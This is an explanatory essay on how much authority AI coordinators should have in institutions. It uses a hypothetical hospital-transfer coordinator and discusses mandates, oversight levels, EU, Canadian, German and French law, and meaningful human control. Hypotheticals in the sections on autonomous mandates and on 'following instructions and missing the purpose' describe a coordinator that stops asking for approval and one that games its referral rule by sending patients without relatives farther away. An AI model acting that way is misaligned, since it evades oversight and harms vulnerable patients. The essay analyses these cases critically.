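# AI Coordinators Under Human-Defined Mandates: Where the Limits of Their Authority Should Sit in Institutions

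## What an AI coordinator is and what its mandate contains

An AI coordinator is an AI system that gathers information, ranks options, assigns tasks or recommends decisions across several people, units or other AI agents. Hospitals, government agencies, banks and firms have begun to use coordinators, some of which carry out decisions as well as recommend them. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a move in public administration from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act, where a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. An institution that installs a coordinator must therefore decide how much the system may do, who sets the limits, and how to make those limits hold in practice.

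### From decision support to coordination

A decision support system makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. For example, *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* describes software that selects a receiving hospital for an ambulance patient based on the patient's condition and on hospital data, such as emergency department crowding, that the ambulance crew cannot easily check on the road.

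In automated decision-making, a program applies a rule or a statistical model to each case, and the result takes effect without a person deciding that case. For example, a tax office's computer might issue a penalty for a late return.

An AI agent works towards a goal over several steps and chooses at least some of them itself. Given the same late return, an agent might look up the taxpayer's file, write a letter, wait for the answer and then decide what to do next. There is no agreed definition, and *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, counts around ten proposed ones in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes common features of agents, namely some independent planning,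 decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user-defined goal.

Unlike a tool that serves one ward, a coordinator can compare options across wards and assign the work that follows. People did this job long before software did. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals in the Amsterdam region reported their free beds to a regional coordinator three times a day. A hospital that needed to move a patient sent in a form stating the level of care and amount of oxygen required, and the coordinator checked with the hospitals that had declared space (*Experience of the Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Patient Care in the Amsterdam Region*). *Patient coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Amsterdam region* estimates the effect of this system by comparing it with a simulation that had no regional layer, in which each hospital decided alone.

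Some evidence suggests that the coordination layer matters. *Statewide Transfer Coordination and Patient Transfer Rates Among Hospitals During Occupancy Stress* covers 441,709 transfers between hospitals in eight US states. Opening a state coordination centre during the pandemic was associated with an immediate rise of an estimated 35% in the transfer rate. This figure does not measure how patients fared, and it concerns coordination in general rather than AI.

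An AI coordinator can assign work to other software or to people. IMDA describes the first arrangement as the "supervisor" pattern, in which one agent coordinates specialised agents under it and calls on each when needed. Software that assigns work to people is already common. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the examples of ride-hailing and logistics, where algorithms allocate and sequence tasks, set performance measures and enforce norms of behaviour. The paper adds that a growing literature links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks.

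A hypothetical regional health authority is responsible for twelve hospitals and runs an AI coordinator that proposes about 200 patient transfers a day, or one every seven minutes. The coordinator reads bed counts, staffing, ambulance positions and a clinical summary of each patient. It ranks the possible receiving hospitals and drafts the tasks each transfer requires, such as sending a vehicle, preparing a bed and perhaps assigning a nurse to travel with the patient. This scale is plausible. US hospitals transfer over a million patients for admission each year, according to *Interfacility Patient Transfers During COVID-19 Pandemic*. *Operation of national coordinating service for interhospital transfer from emergency departments* describes a national service that Korea has run since 2014, in which emergency physicians and two or three coordinators arrange transfers day and night among some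 400 emergency departments.

### Authority and autonomy

A coordinator's authority is what it has permission to do, while its autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps towards a goal without asking a person. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and its permissions for them, and autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

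Authority and autonomy vary separately. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has low authority and medium autonomy. IMDA uses the example of a software engineering agent. If the agent may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but may not change one, it has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. If it may modify files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at each step, it has a large action-space and little autonomy. Similarly, the transfer coordinator might have permission only to read bed data but decide for itself which data to fetch and how to weigh them, or it might have permission to reserve beds and book ambulances but have to follow a fixed checklist. Larsen treats authority and autonomy as design choices, not properties of the technology, so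 a better model does not gain more authority unless somebody grants it.

Authority also differs from technical ability, and IMDA's wording is less helpful here because it puts "authority" and "capabilities" under one heading, action-space. Suppose that the coordinator's login to a hospital's computer system would let it cancel operations, although nobody has permitted it to. Its ability then exceeds its authority, and the institution needs to know about that gap. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) separates the two and defines authority as the permissions granted, which may include permission to represent the organisation and, if explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. According to its foreword, organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do.

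*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how people hand tasks to agents, counts discretion over how an agent carries out a task as a form of authority, whereas IMDA would call it autonomy.

### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA sorts the involvement of people into four levels, each with less case-by-case approval than the one before. Applied to the transfer coordinator, they look like this:

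- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action. A duty manager would approve each of the 200 transfers.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can pause it or take over the work at any time. The coordinator might compare hospitals and draft the paperwork unaided, then stop before it reserves a bed.
- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after a failure. The coordinator would arrange routine transfers alone and ask about, say, a patient in intensive care.
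- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards. The duty manager would read the log the next morning.

The levels describe how often a person approves something, but they do not establish meaningful human control. That stricter standard requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to someone who understands it and can answer for it.

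### The parts of a mandate

A mandate is the grant under which a coordinator works, and the principal is the person or institution it acts for. Administrative law already sets out in some detail what a mandate involves. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act, in the English translation hosted by Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, defines it as the power to make orders in the name of an administrative authority. An order made within the mandate's limits counts as the authority's own. The authority keeps its power and can still decide a case itself, give general or case-specific directions, ask for information, and revoke the mandate at any time. The holder can grant a sub-mandate only if the authority allows it. According to *Mandate and delegation*, a glossary entry by the law firm Law & More, municipalities and agencies keep registers that list, for each power, who may decide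 and up to what amount or category. These rules concern officials and public bodies, not software, but such a register entry comes close to what a coordinator needs.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, translates the civil-law version of the idea into a record that a computer can check:

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

Here *id* is an identifier, *P* the principal, *A* the agent, Σ the scope, Γ the conditions on the setting (such as hours of the day or a declared purpose), *V* the period of validity, *D* the rules for passing authority on, and σ the principal's digital signature. The scope is a list of grants, and each grant has four parts of its own:

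g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

The first, τ, names a tool. Π restricts the values that the agent may give it, κ determines whether a call within those restrictions runs automatically, waits for a person's confirmation or is forbidden, and *q* is an optional quota. One grant for the transfer coordinator might cover the bed-reservation tool (τ), for adult patients in a stable condition (Π), automatically (κ), for at most twenty beds a day (*q*). Another might let it book a helicopter, but only after a person confirms. Because κ is set for each grant rather than for the whole agent, one coordinator can work at several of IMDA's levels at once. Racioppi's system is still under construction and has no test results yet, so it is useful here only as a careful list of parts.

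Other lists partly overlap with this one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) lists the goal, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The World Economic Forum proposes a seven-section written profile for each deployment. The profile includes much of the same information and adds test evidence, a log of incidents and changes, named signatories, and dates for renewing the authorisation. A mandate for the transfer coordinator that draws on all of these lists could read as follows.

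| Part of the mandate | Invented entry for the transfer coordinator |
|---|---|
| Principal | The regional health authority |
| Purpose | Find a suitable bed for patients whose own hospital cannot provide one |
| Permitted actions | Read bed and staffing data; rank receiving hospitals; reserve a bed for up to an hour |
| Forbidden actions | Cancel an operation; discharge a patient; alter a medical record |
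| Limits | Adult patients in a stable condition; at most twenty reservations a day |
| Points of referral to a person | Intensive-care patients; journeys over ninety minutes; any objection from a doctor, patient or family |
| Duration | Twelve months, after which the mandate lapses |
| Passing work on | May request a vehicle from an ambulance-scheduling agent |
| Change and revocation | The medical director can suspend the mandate; only the authority's board can widen it |

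Referral to a person, or to a higher authority, is escalation: the coordinator passes the decision on instead of acting on it.

The entry on delegation needs its own rule, since a coordinator that can hand tasks to other agents might otherwise use them to do what it has no authority to do itself. The usual rule is attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it passes down a chain. In Racioppi's formal version, a sub-mandate M′ is valid under M only if Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V, meaning that it covers no new actions, drops no conditions and lasts no longer. An action that needed confirmation also may not become automatic further down the chain. The World Economic Forum reaches the same result by intersection, limiting an agent to the permissions that it shares with the agent calling it. Even if the ambulance-scheduling agent can send helicopters for other clients, it cannot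 send one for a coordinator that has no authority to order it.

Revoking a mandate also takes more than a decision to stop. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside a person's online accounts, proposes that revocation should cancel the agent's active credentials, halt pending automated steps and, where the law requires, trigger the deletion of data. For the health authority, the pending steps would be the beds already on hold and the ambulances already on their way. Dias Ferreira adds that revoking a mandate and switching off a system are separate powers, which different parties may hold. Revocation ends the agent's right to act for the principal but does not itself stop the system from running. If a vendor runs the coordinator on its own servers, the health authority may be able to revoke the mandate but not shut the system down.

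### Human-defined, open-ended and autonomous mandates

Mandates for an AI coordinator differ in who sets its goal, who can widen its authority, and who can revoke it.

| Mandate | Who sets the goal? | Who can widen the authority? | Who can revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-defined, with specific limits | People | People, by amending the mandate | People |
| Open-ended | People, in broad terms | People, though the AI settles most of the means and limits | People |
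| Autonomous | The AI, at the start or by later changes | The AI | Possibly no one, in practice |

People set the goals and limits of a human-defined mandate and keep the power to change or revoke it. Under the invented mandate for the transfer coordinator, for example, a ward manager's instruction to cancel an operation to free a bed has no effect on the coordinator's authority. Dias Ferreira generalizes this, holding that an instruction, however clear, does not broaden a mandate unless the principal issues it as an amendment. Likewise, he holds that an agent may learn to act better within its bounds, but its authority changes only by explicit approval.

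An open-ended mandate is also human-defined, but it states a broad goal and leaves most of the means and limits to the AI. The health authority might write, "Keep every hospital below 95% occupancy." To do that, the coordinator could move patients, divert ambulances, press wards to discharge people sooner or postpone planned surgery, and the mandate would not specify which of these the authority had in mind. The board could still withdraw the mandate immediately.

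A mandate is autonomous if the AI sets or widens its own goals or authority, or if no person can in practice revoke them. This can happen without anyone planning it. The coordinator might observe that doctors approve nearly all intensive-care transfers and, if its software lets it, stop asking them. Or the limits might stay as written while the twelve hospitals close their own transfer desks and lose the staff who knew how to run them. The board would still have the power to revoke the coordinator's authority, but could not use it without stranding patients.

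None of these three terms has a settled meaning. Dias Ferreira calls an agent autonomous only when no mandate is in force, so an "autonomous mandate" would be a contradiction. By that definition, a self-driving car is a delegated agent, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Tomašev and colleagues use "delegation" for any allocation of a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. In the Dutch statute the term is narrower, and delegation goes further than a mandate because the power itself passes to another body, which takes responsibility for its use. The original authority can no longer decide cases itself, although it may still repeal the delegation.

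There are four competing views on how much authority a coordinator such as the health authority's should have. The first is that a person must make every consequential decision, and the coordinator may only inform and advise. The second is that people should control the coordinator by setting limits in advance, within which it may act without asking about each case. The third is that its authority should depend on measured performance, growing as it proves reliable and shrinking when it does not. The fourth is that people must never delegate certain kinds of authority, however well the coordinator performs.

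## The view that a person must make every consequential decision

On this view, a decision is consequential if its outcome seriously affects someone. The transfer coordinator could query a bed database without approval and prepare everything up to the ambulance booking, but a doctor or duty manager would decide whether and where the patient moves.

Germany's digital ministry takes this position on AI agents in public offices. According to *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen*, an article on the news site Netzpolitik, the ministry wants agents to check applications for completeness or black out personal data in documents, but it wants a person to always make the final decision.

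### Reasons, judgment and responsibility

Suppose the coordinator proposes moving an elderly man to a hospital ninety kilometres away. The move is medically sound, but his wife visits every day and cannot drive. Defenders of human decision-making hold that the authority owes him not only a list of the factors behind the ranking but also a chance, before he is moved, to make his case to a person who might be persuaded.

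The philosopher John Tasioulas makes a similar argument about courts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He argues that the debate on AI judges has focused on whether their rulings would match the law and has neglected the process, including whether the judge can explain a ruling, answer for it and stand in a reciprocal relation to the person judged. He does not conclude that AI may never replace a judge. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson develop the point about reciprocity in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that in a democracy, people who exercise certain kinds of judgment should themselves be vulnerable to its processes and effects.

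The argument that the decider should be someone who could be in the affected person's position is a better foundation for this view than the claim that software cannot respond to reasons. Current AI models can read the man's objection, weigh it against the bed shortage and write a clear letter changing the recommendation. But unlike the coordinator, the duty manager may one day be a patient in the same region. The argument is stronger for the last intensive-care bed than for a taxi refund, where few people would care whether the decider could be in their position.

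A separate argument concerns discretion, which legislators often give an authority because they cannot foresee every case. The authority must then consider the case in front of it. An official who instead applies one fixed rule to everybody makes a legal error that English lawyers call fettering discretion. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom.

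Politicians made the same argument when Bavaria's parliament voted to let AI make discretionary decisions. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* quotes Johannes Becher of the Greens, who called the law a "blank cheque" for AI and said that a person must still decide wherever a case needs sensitivity. The argument from discretion is weak in routine cases such as the government's examples of simple building permits, event approvals and vehicle registrations. Modern AI models also do not apply one fixed rule, as older programs did. The argument is stronger where relevant facts are missing from the record. A nurse may know about visits from the patient's wife that the clinical summary does not mention, and even a better model cannot weigh a fact that nobody has entered.

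The third argument is that responsibility requires a person who made the decision. Austrian law required a person to approve each administrative decision. Notes on the draft reform, published by the Austrian Parliament, describe this approval as an act of will by the authority in the individual case and conclude that full automation is incompatible with it. According to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, the lower house has since voted to allow written first-instance decisions that no person has seen, even where the authority has discretion. These decisions will no longer carry the name of a responsible person. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, objected that the law leaves responsibility for errors unsettled. When a decision carries the name of the person who made it, that person had the opportunity to refuse, and the person affected knows whom to ask for an explanation. A signature has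 this value only if the signatory examines the proposal.

### The debate on a right to a human decision

Some lawyers treat a human decision as an individual's right. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives this view some support by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), US legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a person decide. He examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that automated state action is poorly reasoned or insufficiently individual, and harm to third parties. He finds that none justifies a general right, and instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk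 of deteriorating on the journey do deteriorate.

Defenders can reply that calibration is measured across many decisions, so a coordinator might be perfectly calibrated over a year and still overlook the fact that should have settled the patient's case. Huq's argument still counts against anyone who supports human decisions because of their accuracy, since a tired duty manager may overlook more. The right to a human decision therefore has to rest mainly on what the authority owes the person, even if decisions are somewhat less accurate as a result.

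Austria's reform offers a compromise in which the machine decides first and the affected person can object within two weeks, with or without reasons. An objection cancels the decision retroactively. This could work well for a parking fine, but cancelling a hospital transfer retroactively does not bring the patient back. An objection would have to stop the transfer before departure, and an unconscious patient could not object at all.

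### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients and dispatching emergency medical services. The transfer coordinator would probably be high-risk under Annex III if it ranks emergency patients. Software that counts as a medical device can also be high-risk under the Act's rules on regulated products.

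Article 14 obliges the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- *Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults.* The vendor might disclose that the coordinator ranks badly when hospitals report their beds late, and show the duty manager how old each bed count is.
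- *Remain aware of automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. The Act mentions systems that make recommendations for human decisions in particular, so a purely advisory coordinator still needs this safeguard.
- *Interpret the output correctly.* A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that a hospital accepts the patient, or only a better match than a score of 0.7.
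- *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* The duty manager could send the elderly man to a nearer hospital that the coordinator had ranked fourth.
- *Intervene or stop the system*, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the coordinator, a safe state might mean that ambulances already on the road complete their journeys while no new transfers begin.

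Article 26 also requires the deployer, here the health authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to intervene, but generally not that a person make each decision. A coordinator that reserves beds by itself while a duty manager watches could comply. The article comes closest to requiring human decisions in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some law enforcement and border uses are exempt from this rule.

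None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, due to start on 2 August 2026. According to its recitals, delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had proposed making the start date depend on the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. None of the main changes the firm lists concerns the wording of Article 14.

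The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the health authority bought its coordinator in early 2027 and didn't significantly change the design, it could wait until 2030. A private hospital group with the same product, also unchanged, might have no deadline.

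The amending regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the categories that make AI in regulated products high-risk. Systems intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency no longer count. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, a vendor might try to present the coordinator as a tool for using beds efficiently. But Orrick notes that systems still qualify if their failure would endanger health, and the separate Annex III entry on emergency triage would apply regardless.

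### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in decisions that could do more harm. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment before it uses a system, publish the results, and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The directive binds only federal departments, but a regional health authority could easily apply the same method.

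The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who makes the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
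| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person |

If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A score of 58% would then fall below 50%, moving the system from Level III to Level II and removing the requirement for a human decision. Good safeguards can therefore replace a human decider in cases near the threshold, which a strict defender of human decisions would reject. In an older version of its instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also told departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer if they did not know the right one. For risk questions, that could make a poorly understood system look safer than it is.

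Moving a stable patient to a neighbouring hospital would probably have Level II effects, while sending the wrong patient away from intensive care could be fatal. But the assessment gives the whole system one level, so the health authority would have to either put a person in charge of every transfer or split the coordinator into two systems, with a routine one that could act alone. Keeping the coordinator advisory would not avoid the assessment because, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

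### Discretion in German law

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act instead limits automation according to whether the authority has a choice to make. As given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online edition of the Act, it allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a legal condition holds, as when an examiner grades an essay.

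The section covers formal administrative decisions, so it would apply to most clinical transfers only by analogy. By that analogy, the coordinator could not choose between several suitable hospitals, because that choice is discretionary, but it could calculate a travel refund whose amount the law fixes. The seriousness of the outcome does not affect whether a decision may be automated. If a statute permitted automation and set a strict age limit for an expensive treatment, a program could refuse the treatment without anyone seeing the case.

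German tax and social law is more permissive. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that authorities in these fields may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. They do not need a separate legal provision for each use.

The federal government wants to extend this approach. Parliament amended the Administrative Procedure Act in May 2026, but the changes in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) do not affect section 35a. In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), the federal and state governments had already agreed to make AI easier to use by the end of 2027. The federal government is to replace the present rule with a general permission, subject to statutory prohibitions.

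Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* describes the interior ministry's draft, which was due before the cabinet on 2 December 2026. Each authority would decide whether to automate, but an official would still handle cases that involve a reasoned request for closer examination, a serious effect on fundamental rights or a complex balancing of interests. Authorities would also need controls such as risk management systems, but the draft does not specify them.

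This would bring the general rule close to the one in tax law, and much would then depend on how an authority identifies the exceptions. If the elderly man writes that his wife cannot travel, somebody has to recognise his letter as a reasoned request. If the coordinator sorts the letters, it decides which cases reach a person, and an official may never see the ones it misclassifies.

### Explainability in French law

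In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public bodies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm (decision no. 2018-765 DC). The Council relied on several safeguards. The public body must state that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If the affected person appeals to the administration, it must not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. Public bodies also must not rely solely on an algorithm if the processing involves sensitive data, such as health data.

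The body must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded from this duty that algorithms that can revise their own rules cannot be the sole basis for an individual administrative decision without the responsible body's control and validation.

This does not rule out all machine learning. Suppose that the transfer coordinator adjusts its ranking every night according to which transfers the hospitals accepted. After a month, the authority might be unable to explain why the coordinator ranked one hospital above another on a particular day. The authority would meet the condition on self-revision if it froze, tested and approved each version before use. It would still have to explain individual results in detail, which is difficult for a large neural network even if the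 network never changes. Even if the authority could do so, the ban on sensitive data would apply because the coordinator reads clinical summaries. The coordinator could advise a doctor, but its output could not be the sole basis for an administrative decision.

### Where the four rules part

| Rule | Main criterion | Result for the transfer coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Impact, judged by type of use | People must be able to understand, override and stop it, but need not make each decision |
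| Canadian directive | Impact, scored for each system | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| German section 35a | Discretion | A person chooses between suitable hospitals; software may calculate a fixed refund |
| French decision of 2018 | Explainability and control | No sole reliance on an algorithm that revises itself unchecked; health data rule out sole reliance in any case |

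The discretion test follows from the argument about judgment, and the explainability test from the argument about reasons. Either can give the opposite answer from the impact test. Permission for a small street party may involve discretion but little harm, so the present German rule requires an official and the Canadian rule probably would not. The reverse is true of the strict age limit for treatment, which leaves no discretion but can do serious harm. None of the four rules requires a person to decide every consequential case. A health authority that wanted this would have to combine the criteria, leaving a decision to a person if it could do serious harm, if it involved discretion, or if nobody could explain the coordinator's proposal.

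### The cost in speed and consistency

The Bavarian government argues that AI can make some decisions faster and more consistently. The health authority has to ask how much speed and consistency it would lose by letting the coordinator only advise.

Ordinary staffing costs look manageable. At five minutes each, 200 transfer reviews a day take 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about two eight-hour shifts. The coordinator would still save time by collecting bed counts and drafting documents before each decision. In Korea's national transfer service, people already make the arrangements around the clock. It is also uncertain how much time AI saves. *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen* reports that the digital ministry gave Netzpolitik no evidence that AI programs relieve public staff or speed up their work.

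Surges are a harder problem. If a power cut at one hospital produces thirty transfer requests at once, a single reviewer needs two and a half hours to clear them. The coordinator can put the most urgent cases first and the authority can call in more reviewers, but some patients will wait longer than if the coordinator acted alone.

The loss of consistency is smaller, because advice can make human decisions more uniform. The coordinator could show the duty manager how colleagues decided similar cases and ask for a written reason whenever the manager departs from the pattern. Under full automation, a coordinator that undervalues family circumstances makes the same mistake in all twelve hospitals, whereas some duty managers would notice and correct it.

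This view is hardest to maintain when there are many decisions. At 2,000 transfers a day, a person would have to make a decision every 43 seconds on average, and five-minute reviews would occupy about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The authority could pay for these reviewers, shorten the reviews or count fewer decisions as consequential. If the reviews were very short, a person would still sign each decision but without most of the judgment that justified requiring a signature. If the authority cannot pay for more reviewers, a defender of this view therefore does better to let the coordinator handle short journeys by stable patients who have not objected, so that reviewers have enough time for the rest.

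## The view that control lies in limits set in advance

People can also control a coordinator by setting its limits in advance and letting it decide cases alone within them. Defenders of this arrangement have to explain why it counts as control, since nobody from the health authority takes part when the coordinator picks a hospital for a patient. Their fullest explanation came from a debate about weapons.

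### Meaningful human control and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics object that such a weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, that no machine should have power over a person's life, and that after an unlawful killing there may be nobody to hold responsible. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who urged the British government in 2013 to require such control over individual attacks. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on these weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Supporters and critics could both accept it, but they have never agreed on a definition. The UN expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control",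 probably, Wood suggests, because some states found the older wording too political.

Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. But Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they deploy a weapon, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. The health authority faces a similar choice between approving each transfer and relying on a mandate.

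Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, turned the phrase into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree with Roorda that a person can control an act from a distance in space and time, and they argue that being present is little evidence of control. An operator who pushes a button whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but lacks the information and options to influence what happens. A duty manager who sees only a patient's age and the name of a hospital has little more. They also think existing procedures are not enough, because a commander may follow them and still not understand how robust the weapon's software is, or whether her staff could switch it off in time.

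### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, and it has two halves. Suppose the reason is a patient's need for regular dialysis:

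- If a patient needed dialysis, the coordinator would choose a hospital that offers it.
- If the same patient did not need dialysis, the coordinator would not restrict its choice in this way.

A good record does not establish either half. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The coordinator might likewise send every dialysis patient to the right hospital for a year only because they all live in the town with the dialysis unit, and then send a patient who lives elsewhere to the wrong one.

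In this theory, the system includes the operators, procedures and surroundings as well as the software. People can therefore improve tracking, which is how well the system responds to the right reasons, by changing or limiting the situations a machine encounters. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads with separate cycle lanes, and a coordinator that misjudges children might be under control if its mandate covers only adults.

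Control does not make a system good, because the reasons the system tracks, whether those of operators, designers or legislators, may be bad. A commander can have meaningful control over a weapon while knowingly using it for an unlawful attack. A health authority could likewise have meaningful control over a coordinator that it deliberately used to move poorer patients out of its best hospitals.

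The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that late bed reports spoil the ranking but leave responsibility to the customer, while the medical director accepts responsibility but has never heard of the fault. Then nobody satisfies the condition. Teaching the medical director about the fault might change that, but naming her in a contract clause would not.

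Tracing is an established idea in the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Responsibility for a hospital transfer may likewise trace back to a decision the authority made months earlier, when it set the coordinator's limits.

### Following instructions and missing the purpose

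Human reasons for an action can be closer to it or further from it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a driver who steers right because she wants to leave the motorway, get home, and be well rested the next day. Her intention to leave the motorway is a proximal reason, close to the action in time and simple in content. Her plan to get home safely is a more distal reason, and values, social norms and laws are more distal than that.

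Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this distinction to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors did not recognise. The car responded to the driver's proximal intentions. He had chosen to let it steer, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not slow down and pull over by itself when he did not react to its warnings. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a system more responsive to the relevant human reasons.

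Something similar can happen in the hospital network. Suppose that the coordinator must complete transfers quickly and refer any objection from a patient or family to a person. Referrals take time, so it starts giving the nearby beds to patients whose relatives might object and the distant beds to patients without any. In one month it moves 450 patients with relatives an average of 25 minutes away, and 150 patients without relatives an average of 70 minutes away. Every patient is a stable adult, no journey exceeds ninety minutes, and the coordinator refers every objection, so it has followed all its instructions. But the authority introduced referrals to protect patients who would suffer from a move, and the longest journeys now fall on patients who have nobody to object for them.

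Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple pair of rules for conflicts between reasons:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In their illustration, a driver called John wants to drive past an accident, but he has a legal duty to help, so his car disables the accelerator and pulls over. They do not necessarily recommend such a car, and they note that a different policy could favour the driver's freedom.

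The rules would require the transfer coordinator to put fair treatment of patients ahead of speed. They would also let it refuse a ward manager's instruction that conflicts with the authority's purposes, but a coordinator that misread those purposes would refuse sound instructions. The authority could avoid this by having a person settle such conflicts, though this would add some delay. Involving a person would fit the theory, since people are part of the system and can supply judgment that the software lacks.

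### Which reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "reasons" in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, rather than just people's motives, because the theories of responsibility behind this kind of control depend on such reasons. A drug addict acts on her own desires but lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Managers at the health authority might want wards emptied before the monthly occupancy figures come out, and a coordinator that tracked this motive would move patients who were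 better off staying.

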